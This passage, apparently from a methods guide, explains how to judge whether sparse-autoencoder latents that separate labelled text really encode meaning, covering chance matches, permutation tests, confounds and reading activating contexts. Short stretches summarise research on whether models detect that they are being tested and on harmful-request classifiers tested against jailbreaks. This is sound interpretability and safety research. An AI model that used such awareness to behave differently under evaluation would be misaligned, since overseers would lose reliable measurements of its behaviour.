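Before latents are ranked, the passages should have equal lengths, and latents aligned with the first principal component should be left out. Dense latents should be kept on a separate list rather than deleted. Rare latents also need their own ranking. A simple way to do this is to sort latents into bands by the number of passages on which they are active, then take the highest-variance latents from each band. The concept latent from the example would then be compared with others that are active on about 2% of the passages, while the formatting latent, active on half of them, would be in a different band. A latent that is active on only two or three passages still has too little data for any of these scores, so the SAE should be run on more text.

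## Whether separating labelled passages is evidence of meaning

Ranking latents by group difference produces a short list of those that separate two sets of labelled passages. A latent that is active on the passages labelled X and not on the others does not necessarily represent X. An SAE has so many latents that some will match any labelling by chance. Others will match because of a confound, a property such as length or layout that correlates with the label. A researcher has to rule out both before treating the separation as evidence of meaning, and even then the evidence is weaker than it seems.

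### How many latents separate the groups by luck

Suppose a researcher collects eight passages that contain reasoning and eight that don't, and runs them through an SAE with 32,768 latents. A latent separates the groups perfectly if its lowest pooled activation in one group is above its highest in the other.

There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the sixteen passages carry the label "reasoning". If a latent has nothing to do with reasoning, all of them are equally likely. Exactly two give perfect separation, because the reasoning passages must take either the top eight places or the bottom eight when the passages are sorted by activation. The chance for one latent is therefore 2/12,870, and with 32,768 latents we should expect about five to separate the groups perfectly by luck. The number depends heavily on the size of the groups:

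| Passages per group | Ways to assign the labels | Latents expected to separate by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 924 | 71 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 2,704,156 | 0.02 |

This calculation assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that every assignment is equally likely for an unrelated latent, and that no two passages have the same activation. The first assumption fails if the passages are not independent. If all eight reasoning passages come from the same geometry textbook, every latent that responds to geometry will separate the groups. The second routinely fails for SAE latents because they are zero on most text. A latent that is active on fewer than eight of the sixteen passages is zero on at least nine, and nine passages can't all fit in one group, so it can't separate the groups perfectly. If only 2% of the latents are active on eight or more passages,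 the expected number that separate the groups by chance falls from five to 0.1.

Ties at zero lower these counts but don't remove the problem, because researchers rarely insist on perfect separation. A latent that is active on five reasoning passages and nothing else looks just as convincing. When a latent is active on five of the sixteen passages, all five fall in the same group by chance 2.6% of the time. Among 1,000 such latents, about 26 would look exclusive to one group.

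### Permutation tests and held-out passages

At the conventional 5% threshold, about 1,640 of 32,768 unrelated latents would count as significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 1.5 in a million. With eight passages per group, a test that uses only the order of the activations can't reach this threshold, because even a latent that separates the groups perfectly has a p-value of 2/12,870. Such a test needs at least twelve passages per group.

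A permutation test adapts to the data, including the ties and the correlations between latents:

1. Compute the group score of every latent with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the passages, recompute all the scores, and record only the highest.
3. Repeat this many times. A latent's p-value is the number of shuffles whose highest score reached the latent's real score, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles, plus one.

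Adding one keeps the p-value from being zero, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. The test records the best score among all the latents for each shuffle, so a latent passes only if it beats the best score that shuffling usually produces. Brain-imaging researchers use the same method when they compare thousands of locations between groups of people. *AGFS-Tractometry* (2025), for example, shuffles the subjects' labels and keeps only differences larger than the largest ones that shuffling produces.

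Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied this test to answers from the model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. One group contained 1,633 answers to introspective prompts such as "what fascinates you?", and the other 1,994 recipes and car-repair instructions. On each of 200 shuffles they recorded the largest mean difference of any latent, which shows how big a difference chance alone can produce. The test can't rule out a surface cue, though. The researchers included an introspective answer only if it used at least one of eight nouns for mental or philosophical categories, so a latent that responded to those nouns alone could pass easily.

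The choice of score also affects which latents can pass. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used the raw mean difference because noise inflated a standardised score in their shuffles. But with this score, latents with large, variable activations set the threshold for all the others, and a reliable latent with small activations may miss it.

Testing on held-out passages is a simpler safeguard. The researcher picks candidate latents using half of the passages and tests them on the other half. If 100 unrelated latents are picked from the first half, each has a 1 in 12,870 chance of separating eight new passages per group in the predicted direction, so we should expect about 0.008 of them to pass by chance. This only works if the held-out passages play no part in the choice, so Delisle and Tan removed duplicate texts, including test texts that also appeared in the training set. When they used cross-validation,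 which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, they chose the latents afresh each time, because choosing them once from all the data would have let the test passages influence the choice.

### False discovery rates and knockoffs

Bonferroni and the permutation test limit the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than necessary for someone who plans to examine a hundred latents and can tolerate a few bad ones. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) contrasts this with controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results kept. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values from the m tests from smallest to largest and keeps the first j, where j is the largest number for which the j-th p-value is at most j/m times the tolerated share. To keep 100 of 32,768 latents with a tolerated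 share of 10%, the hundredth p-value must be 0.0003 or less.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls the same rate with knockoffs, a method designed for variables that are correlated with each other. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy from the activations alone, without looking at the labels. The copies have the same correlations with the other latents as the originals do. A classifier then predicts the labels from the originals and copies together, and each latent gets a score:

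W = size of the latent's coefficient − size of its copy's coefficient

A latent that adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents carry is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. So the number of latents with W at or below −t is an estimate of how many uninformative ones have W at or above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

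The paper applied this to 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from one layer of the small model Pythia-70M. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. For the ratio to stay under 0.1, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The paper concludes that about a quarter of these latents carry genuine information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The first conclusion follows, with the caveat that the guarantee requires the copies to imitate the distribution of the latents accurately. The paper generates the copies from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are never negative and are often exactly zero. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a latent can also fail when there are too few data or when another latent carries the same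 information. The paper also interprets the most negative scores, down to −0.445, as a sign of misleading latents, but uninformative latents get negative scores half the time by chance.

"Real" in the paper's title means that the association with the label isn't due to chance. A latent that responds only to the word "boring" really is associated with negative reviews, so it should pass the test.

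### Topic, length, source and layout

None of these corrections helps with confounds, because a confound is a real association that will also appear in held-out passages from the same collection.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the single latent that best separated the classes in each of 113 labelled datasets. In a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, one latent had an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers read activations at the last token, so this small difference was enough to produce the score. In another dataset, a latent that responds to strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama years with an AUROC of 0.78.

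*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) found that length was a confound when comparing responses that human raters had chosen or rejected in a dataset for training models to be harmless. Some latents that differed between the two groups had the expected labels, such as "crime and malicious activities", but others had labels such as "quotes and speech" and "transition words and phrases". The paper traced these other latents to the choices raters were given. They often had to choose between an unhelpful answer, which was often a single irrelevant sentence, and a harmful one, which was longer and contained quotations and formal language.

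Collecting the two groups from different sources is another common cause. In a 2025 research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. The team found from the latents that the two datasets differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended with a bracket, and had to standardise the format before continuing.

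In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models can tell a test from ordinary use. In an exploratory analysis, they looked for SAE latents in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct whose activations differed between the two kinds of prompt. Most of the latents with large differences concerned formatting. Some promoted digits and capital letters, others promoted fragments of non-English text, and one promoted only unused entries in the model's vocabulary. The researchers also used prompts that varied format and context separately, so a test could look like a casual chat and an ordinary request could look like a benchmark question. The table gives average activations for three latents that were more active on test prompts overall.

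| Format | Context | Latent 134 | Latent 547 | Latent 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Ordinary use, formal | 27.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Benchmark | Ordinary use, rewritten | 33.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Benchmark | Test | 34.9 | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Casual | Ordinary use, formal | 37.1 | 46.6 | 1.1 |
| Casual | Ordinary use, matched | 44.1 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| Casual | Test | 49.3 | 44.6 | 0.04 |

Latent 547 is nearly inactive on benchmark-style prompts, whether or not they are tests, and strongly active on casual ones. Nayan and colleagues describe it as responding to the scaffolding of questions and answers, based on its activations on individual tokens. That fits poorly with its low averages on benchmark questions, but both interpretations concern layout. Latent 15800 is the only one the researchers could assign a meaning. It promotes words for "statement" in several languages and looks promising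 in every row but the last, which shows it inactive on casual tests. A latent for "this is a test" should be active in both formats. Latent 134 is highest on tests within each format, but changing the format affects it more than changing the context.

The model may still distinguish tests from ordinary use in a way that no single latent isolates. For ten Gemma models, the researchers trained classifiers on activation vectors from a different set of prompts, then tested them on the prompts that vary format and context separately. The best layer of each model had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75. Picking the best layer after seeing the results inflates these figures, but some information about context probably remains when the format changes.

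Researchers can check for a confound by comparing only passages that match on the suspected property. If 80% of the reasoning passages and 20% of the others contain numbered lists, a latent that is active on every passage with a list and on no others has an overall AUROC of 0.80. Its AUROC is 0.50 among passages with lists and also among those without, because its activity doesn't vary within either group. The permutation test can control for confounds in the same way if the researcher shuffles labels only among passages of the same length, source or layout.

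*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) sorts its prompts by task, answer and length for this reason. When all the prompts for a task were pooled, differences between the sorted groups accounted for most of the typical latent's apparent association. If there are too many properties for separate comparisons, the researcher can include them in the statistical model that selects the latents, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes. Both methods adjust only for properties the researcher has measured.

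### How much a separation should change our minds

Suppose we have ruled out luck, and the remaining question is whether a latent responds to the concept or to a cue that goes with it. Before looking at any data, we think the chance that it responds to the concept is 0.1. If it does, it separates the passages with probability 0.9. A cue detector also does well on ordinary labelled passages, so let its probability be 0.8. After we observe the separation, Bayes' rule gives

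probability of concept = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 ÷ 0.81 = 0.11

So separating the groups raises the probability that the latent represents the concept from 0.10 to 0.11. More passages of the same kind wouldn't raise it much further, because a cue detector will separate them too. Even if concept latents always separated the groups, the probability would be only 0.12.

Now suppose the researcher adds a test in which both groups contain the cue equally often. A concept latent passes with probability 0.8, and a cue detector passes with probability 0.1. If the latent passes,

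probability of concept = (0.11 × 0.8) ÷ (0.11 × 0.8 + 0.89 × 0.1) = 0.5

If the latent fails the test, the probability drops to about 0.03. A good test can therefore change the probability far more than the original separation did, in either direction. Passing a second test, equally good and independent of the first, would raise the probability to 0.89. Two tests that control for the same cue aren't independent, though, because a latent that responds to some other cue can pass both.

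By the same arithmetic, the original separation is more informative if the labelled passages are balanced for the cue from the start. A cue detector then separates them with probability 0.1 instead of 0.8, and separation alone raises the probability that the latent carries meaning from 0.1 to 0.5. The sentence pairs that Harel-Canada and Sahai used provide this balance for grammatical labels, because the sentences in each pair differ only in one grammatical construction.

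All these numbers are invented, and the result depends on the starting value. A rough guide to that value is the blind test by Wang and colleagues, which 17% of token-level latents passed. Starting from 0.17, the probability rises to 0.19 after the separation and 0.65 after the matched test. The example also leaves out latents that respond partly to the concept and partly to a cue, which may be common.

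Separation is even weaker evidence about whether the model uses the latent. Guo and colleagues ranked latents by how strongly their activations were associated with the model's answers. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while setting the 23rd to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example as an illustration after their main analysis, but the wider results agree with it. They used each latent's association with the answer to predict whether removing the latent would raise or lower the answer's probability. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, these predictions were right in only 17–35% of cases where removal had any effect, while predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91–97%.

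They also prove that collecting better scores from the same prompts wouldn't solve this problem. Activations on natural text vary in only some directions, so the prompts don't show how the model would respond to pushing its activations in any other direction. Two models could behave identically on every observed prompt but respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

### What separation is good for

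If the aim is to find out what distinguishes two collections of text, a latent only has to point to a difference that someone can check by other means, and it doesn't need to represent anything. Jiang and colleagues compared answers from Grok-4 with those of nine other models to 1,000 chat prompts. They relabelled the 200 latents whose frequency differed most, used a language model to condense the labels into at most ten hypotheses, and used a judge model to check every answer for each property. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than the others. That finding rests on the judge model's assessment of the answers, so it would hold even if the original latent responded only to the phrase "if you meant". The approach also cost between a half and an eighth as much as having a language model propose the differences directly.

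Sometimes the purpose of such a search is to find surface cues. In another experiment, the researchers planted a few odd texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis, in a collection of about a thousand. Pairs of latents that occurred together revealed the planted patterns. A language model that read the collection directly found the patterns when the texts were in some orders but missed them in others.

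Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better than simpler methods at listing concepts that nobody has thought of, although simpler methods can detect a concept once someone has named it. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) points out that if the SAE was trained on an outside collection, that training can count as generating the hypotheses. A researcher can then test all the latents on the new texts, correcting for the number of latents, without first setting aside half the texts to find candidates.

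Girrbach and Akata (2026) go further in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, arguing that SAEs are naturally suited to thematic analysis. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of themes, and each theme as a set of words with different probabilities. They adapt this to embeddings, vectors that represent whole documents, by treating each embedding as the sum of many small contributions, each along the direction of one theme, plus random noise. If the noise is Gaussian and the total strength of the themes follows an exponential distribution, finding the most probable mixture of themes for an embedding means minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity, which is the SAE's training loss. Each decoder direction is then a theme, and each activation is the amount of that theme in the document.

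The derivation assumes that there are many small contributions, that contributions from the same theme all point the same way, and that themes vary independently. It shows that the loss is compatible with a topic model, but doesn't rule out other interpretations of the latents. Under this reading, if a latent separates two groups of texts, we can conclude that its theme is more common in the first group, but not that the latent represents reasoning, since a theme here is a pattern of words that occur together. Girrbach and Akata interpret each of their latents by estimating a list of word probabilities for it.

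The best evidence that latents can follow content comes from changing how the SAE is trained. An ordinary SAE treats each token separately. To train their temporal SAE, Bhalla and colleagues designated 20% of the latents as high-level and added a loss term that encourages these latents to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different ones on other texts. The other 80% reconstruct what remains. They then joined an extract from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an extract from the *Bhagavad Gita* into one text. The temporal SAE's most active latents switched on and off at the boundaries and stayed fairly steady in between, with labels such as "Worship and spiritual practices" for the *Bhagavad Gita* extract. The most active latents of a comparison SAE fluctuated from token to token and didn't distinguish the passages. Classifiers that used the temporal SAE's latents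 were also better at identifying the subject of an exam question, and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

A latent that stays active while the words change is unlikely to be detecting a single word, so its sustained activity is better evidence of meaning than a difference between two averages. But the new training term rewards latents for tracking any property that stays constant within a text and differs between texts, including subject matter, language, source, register and layout. The *Principia* extract was in Latin, and one of the latents active in this demonstration was labelled "Non-english text". In a similar test, some latents stayed active after the subject had changed, which the researchers think may reflect the model's memory of earlier text. A test of whether the latents follow subject matter in particular would have to join passages that share a language and a format.

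### Single latents compared with linear probes

Comparison with a linear probe also helps show how well a latent separates the passages. The probe is a classifier trained on the labels that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation vector. If it does much better than the best latent, the activations contain information about the label that the latent does not capture.

Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on their 113 datasets with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE classifiers used the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two groups, and the alternatives included ordinary linear probes. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. An SAE classifier performed best on the validation data for 14 datasets, but adding SAEs to the set of methods slightly lowered average test performance.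 SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when there were few examples, unbalanced groups or wrong labels. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, ordinary probes usually generalised better.

One of the eight involved sentences containing the phrase "living room". A single latent detected them with an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. The latent that separated the English sentences almost perfectly was therefore tied largely to the English words.

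A low AUROC can also underrate a latent. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but had an AUROC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences that had been mislabelled as grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, their verdicts disagreed with a quarter of the dataset's labels. On the sentences they judged to be mislabelled, the single latent did better than a classifier with 128 latents, which did better than a linear probe. This is probably because the latent was trained without labels, so it couldn't learn their errors. But an ordinary probe also led the researchers to the labelling mistakes. When they applied a probe to the ChatGPT dataset, it too responded mostly to punctuation, which shows that probes are as vulnerable to confounds as latents are.

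Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected SAEs to do better when conditions change, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would have less room to pick up accidental patterns. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with new jailbreaks (phrasings designed to get around a model's safeguards). Linear probes were close to perfect on both sets. The best single latent did worse, even after the team had trained the SAE further on chat data. Classifiers using five or more latents nearly matched the probes on familiar prompts but, contrary to the team's prediction, transferred less well than the probes to the new datasets. The team cites this among its reasons for giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

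Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not yield classifiers that generalise better, because nothing guarantees that a classifier improves when it relies on fewer concepts. A member of the team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. A commenter suggested that the model may have its own notion of harmful intent, close to the benchmark's but not identical, and that the latent may represent that notion faithfully. A comparison with probes can't rule this out, because the score measures agreement with the human labels.

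A gap between probes and SAEs remains in more recent work. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic activations, so its researchers know exactly which features are active on each example. Probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Some gap is to be expected, because the probes were trained on the correct labels and the SAEs were not.

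*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that probes can also fail on combinations of concepts missing from their training data. In its simplest example, the training data contain the first concept together with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. When the activation vector has fewer dimensions than there are concepts, linear probes fail on the missing pair, and so do SAEs, even those trained with the correct answers. Sparse coding, a slower method that searches for the best combination of directions separately for each input, recovers all three concepts. Labelled passages also leave out many combinations. If all the reasoning passages in a collection are about mathematics, a latent can separate them perfectly and still be inactive on a careful argument about a poem.

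## Reading the passages that activate a latent

A score such as Cohen's d or AUROC compares activations but doesn't show what text produced them. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, had to look at the active tokens to see that their latent for ChatGPT's writing responded mostly to full stops. The next step is therefore to read the passages that activate each candidate most strongly (its top contexts), along with some that activate it more weakly. This takes only a few minutes per latent and rules out many labels, but it rarely confirms one because the same contexts usually fit several.

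### Collecting the contexts

The contexts should come from a large and varied corpus, separate from the labelled passages. If we read only worked solutions, everything that activates the latent will look like reasoning. The corpus should be large because a latent active on one token in 100,000 will be active on only about 100 tokens in a corpus of 10 million.

A common choice is the Pile, a public collection of many smaller datasets, including scientific papers and chat logs. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used it to study neurons that promote a particular next token. Each set of example prompts came from at least two of the smaller datasets, and the paper argues that consistent behaviour means more when the texts are diverse. It also warns that if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text, all the top prompts may come from one dataset. So we should record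 the source of each context. If the strongest contexts all share a source, we should also read the strongest from every other source.

We also need contexts from across the range of activations. Bricken and colleagues point out that many neurons seem to have a single meaning if you read only their strongest examples, and turn out to mix several when you read weaker ones. Here is an invented latent whose highest activation is 10:

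| Activation | Active tokens | Average activation | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 9,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 to 5 | 900 | 3 | 70% |
| 5 to 10 | 100 | 7 | 100% |

Reading only the top twenty contexts overstates how well the label fits, because it fits all of them but only 25% of the tokens on which the latent is active. A random sample of active tokens would include few strong activations, since nine in ten would come from the weakest band. It is better to divide the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and read a few contexts from each. To estimate how often the label fits overall, we then have to weight each interval's result by the number of active tokens in it.

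Weighting by total activation instead gives 35%. This weighting is reasonable if strong activations affect the model's output more than weak ones do. Bricken and colleagues show this for their one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the scores for the next token is almost proportional to its activation. For larger models, they say they rely on conjectures and heuristic arguments.

Near-duplicates also need removing. In one of their larger SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found a sequence of latents that seemed to have memorised part of a legal phrase about "merchantability", which appears at the top of many open-source programs. The ten strongest contexts for a latent like this may be ten copies of one licence, which together count as one piece of evidence. A simple fix is to keep one context per document and drop any that shares most of its wording with a stronger one. If this leaves only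 three of a latent's 200 strongest contexts, the latent probably detects a fixed piece of text.

Each context should mark the token the latent is active on and include enough surrounding text to make sense of it. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one SAE that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. A reader needs to see both the token and its context to label one of these latents "the word *the* in physics" rather than just "physics" or "the". The text before the token is the most important part because, in most current language models, nothing after a token can affect the latent's activation on it. The text after the token is still worth showing, since the latent may help the model predict it.

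### Near misses and blind judgement

Active contexts show only where the latent fires, so we also need near misses, which are passages that resemble the active contexts but don't activate the latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) used them well on a latent from Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a Python program with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". That activation fits at least three labels: typos, typos in Python, and errors in code.

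The researchers found that the latent also activated on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, which ruled out a label restricted to Python. It did not activate when they put the same misspelling into ordinary English directions ("turn rihgt"), so it wasn't a general typo detector. It also activated on a division by zero and on a function call with an invalid input, neither of which contains a typo. The remaining label was "errors in code", although the researchers suspect that the model has many other latents for particular kinds of error.

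Near misses can also come from the corpus. If most of the active contexts contain the word "wait", we can search for passages that contain "wait" but do not activate the latent. If there are many, the word alone is not enough to activate it. We should also look for passages that fit the proposed label but do not activate the latent, though a more specialised latent may be active there instead.

Sometimes the exceptions show that the rule is too narrow. Bricken and colleagues compared a latent for DNA sequences with a simple automatic test that accepted only strings made of the letters A, T, C and G. They read a sample of the disagreements and found that in all but two cases the latent was right and the test was too strict. For instance, the test rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space.

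Once the contexts are ready, the reader should write down a rule for what activates the latent before finding out which group of labelled passages it favours. Someone who knows that a latent is more active on reasoning will look for reasoning in its contexts. The rule should be specific enough for another person to apply to a new passage. For example, "the writer withdraws an earlier statement" is usable, but "something to do with thinking" is too vague. The reader should also write the best surface rule they can find, such as "the word *wait* or a similar interjection", to compare with the first.

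A reader's instructions can settle this competition in advance. Wang and colleagues told the language model describing their latents to summarise the topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function that the contexts shared, and not to look for a trigger token. A model that follows these instructions can't correctly describe a latent that detects the word "wait". The instructions make sense for comparing descriptions of whole passages, but the resulting descriptions aren't evidence that a latent follows meaning. For that question, the researchers used a separate rubric that allows surface rules.

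A second reader should write a rule from the same contexts without seeing the first reader's. If the two rules differ, the contexts don't determine the label. If the rules agree, the second reader can take a shuffled set of ten active and ten silent passages, with the active tokens unmarked, and use the rule to pick out the ten active ones. A guesser would get at least eight right only about 1% of the time. Automated scoring works similarly, with a language model as the second reader.

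### How Anthropic rated latents in 2023 and 2024

Much of this procedure comes from the two Anthropic studies. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more than human judgement, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons blind. They divided the range of activations for each one into 11 equal intervals, as described above. Jermyn first formed an interpretation from the activating text in all the intervals and from the tokens that the latent or neuron promoted. He then scored each interval on these questions:

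| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident are you in the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |
| Do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0 to 5 |
| Do the promoted tokens fit it? | 0 to 3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, are they clearly separate in strength from those that do? | 0 or 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the fourth question doesn't apply when all the promoted tokens fit. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which means he could not even form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. Intervals with stronger activations also fit the interpretations better than those with weaker activations.

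The gap between 12 and 0 is large enough to show that these latents were much easier to describe than the model's neurons. But the rubric has no question about whether the interpretation concerns meaning or form, so a perfect detector of the word "wait" could score 14. Also, one member of the research team did all the rating, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have agreed.

Rating by hand was too slow for the next study. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents and used another model, Claude 3 Opus, as the rater. It saw a label and a passage with the activating text highlighted, and gave a score from 0 to 3:

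- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: the label is only vaguely related, or relates to text far from the highlight.
- 2: the label is loosely related to the highlighted text, or fits text near it.
- 3: the label cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

A rater scored about 1,000 activations of each of four latents for consistency with the latent's label. The four were chosen because their labels were straightforward. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to similar bridges, other monuments and related tourist attractions. For all four latents, the rater judged the strong activations highly consistent with the label, and the scores fell as the activations weakened.

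The researchers offer several explanations for the decline. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly, overlapping directions may add noise, or the label may be slightly wrong. Reading the weak contexts helps us choose between these explanations. If the weak contexts are about other San Francisco landmarks, the latent probably responds to a broader idea with the bridge at its centre. If they have nothing in common with the strong ones, noise or a mixture of meanings is more likely. Templeton and colleagues often found related ideas, though some were distant. For example, a latent for transport infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

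This scoring method can't distinguish between two labels that both fit the examples. The example contexts that Templeton and colleagues show for the bridge latent all contain the bridge's name, so the label "the phrase *Golden Gate Bridge*" would also have scored 3 on each. The evidence against that label came from other tests. The researchers ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several other languages, after removing any English in parentheses. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

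### A rubric that checks for surface rules

Wang and colleagues (2026) built the competition between meaning and form into the rubric itself. For each latent, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reads ten strong contexts, each from a different document that played no part in training. It doesn't see the activation values or the type of SAE. It looks for the most informative explanation that the contexts share and assigns one of three levels:

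| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reusable rule covers at least six contexts |
| 1 | One surface rule alone explains at least eight |
| 2 | One coherent concept or function is the best explanation for at least six |

A latent passes only at level 2, and only if no single surface rule would be enough. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, boilerplate, punctuation, markup and local syntax. The judge also has to list the matching contexts, so its verdict is easy to check.

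In the SAE trained on chunk averages, 35% of latents passed, compared with 17% in the ordinary token-level SAE. With 1,000 latents drawn from each, sampling error is about three percentage points in either direction, which is too small to explain the gap. Bhalla and colleagues' temporal SAE, which encourages some latents to stay steady across neighbouring tokens, did no better than the ordinary one, at 16.8%.

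The rubric is useful because it replaces the impression that a latent looks semantic with a decision other people can repeat. But its categories are debatable. A name counts as a surface rule, so a judge that saw only contexts containing the words "Golden Gate Bridge" would place the Golden Gate Bridge latent at level 1, even though it also responds to the bridge in other languages. Because the ten contexts are all strong activations, a latent can also pass while most of its weaker activations fit a different description.

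The thresholds also favour concepts over surface rules, because a concept needs to cover only six contexts, while a surface rule needs eight to reach level 1.

### Ten contexts that fit two labels

Here are ten invented contexts for one latent, each from a different document, with the active token in bold. One reader proposes the rule "the word *wait*", and another proposes "the writer withdraws or questions an earlier statement".

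| | Context | Has "wait" | Withdraws or questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | That gives 14. **Wait**, I forgot to carry the one. | yes | yes |
| 2 | So x is 3. No, **wait**, x has to be negative. | yes | yes |
| 3 | We turned left at the church. **Wait**, it was right. | yes | yes |
| 4 | The butler did it. But **wait**, he was in Paris. | yes | yes |
| 5 | The total is 30. **Wait**, that counts Monday twice. | yes | yes |
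| 6 | Passengers must **wait** behind the yellow line. | yes | no |
| 7 | Press the button and **wait** for the green light. | yes | no |
| 8 | The area is 12. Hold **on**, I used the wrong side. | no | yes |
| 9 | Lunch is on Tuesday. Scratch **that**, Thursday. | no | yes |
| 10 | Just **wait** until you see the price. | yes | no |

The word rule covers eight of the ten contexts and the concept covers seven. Because a single surface rule explains at least eight, the rubric puts the latent at level 1, and it fails. If the tenth context were instead "The train leaves at eight. Correction: nine.", the word rule would cover seven contexts, one short of the threshold, and the concept would cover eight. The latent would then be at level 2 and pass, although the other nine contexts are the same.

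Chance partly determines which of these sets the judge sees. If three quarters of the latent's strong contexts in the corpus contain "wait", a random set of ten will include at least eight of them 53% of the time. The same latent would fail about half the time and could pass the rest. These errors hardly matter for an average over 1,000 latents, because they partly cancel. But ten contexts are too few to judge a single latent, so we should read about fifty and look at the proportions.

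In the first five contexts, the latent is active on the word "wait", when the model has processed only the earlier statement and "wait" itself. It therefore can't be responding to later words such as "I forgot to carry the one". It might be responding to a mistake the model has already detected, or to a prediction that a correction will follow, but contexts 6 and 7 make both doubtful because they contain nothing to correct.

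Contexts 8 and 9 seem to support the concept, but a longer surface rule can also explain them. A latent that detects a short list of stock phrases, including "wait", "hold on" and "scratch that", would be active on all ten of the original contexts. The concept would look more plausible if contexts 6, 7 and 10 were near the bottom of the latent's activation range and the others near the top. The decisive evidence would come from passages where a writer changes course without any stock phrase, but the corpus may contain few of them.

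### How the corpus supplies a pattern

Reading the passages that activate a latent can reveal only patterns present in the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows that a neuron in BERT, an older language model from Google, may appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something much more complex. The sentences that activated one of these neurons most strongly suggested a different pattern in each corpus the researchers used. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of English sentences in common corpora.

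The passages that activate a latent most strongly can suggest the wrong label, even in a varied corpus. Suppose a latent's activation is the amount of legal language in a passage plus the amount of content about food, each on a scale from 0 to 3. In a corpus of court judgments, the strongest contexts will be full of legal language, and we will label the latent "law". In a corpus of recipes, we will label it "cooking". Mixing the two corpora would reveal both kinds of text. But in a very large and varied corpus, the strongest contexts will be food-safety regulations, which score up to 6, while an ordinary judgment or recipe can't exceed 3. The top twenty will then suggest the label "food-safety regulations", which is precise and plausible but wrong. The judgments and recipes will appear only in the middle of the range, so we need to read the weaker contexts too.

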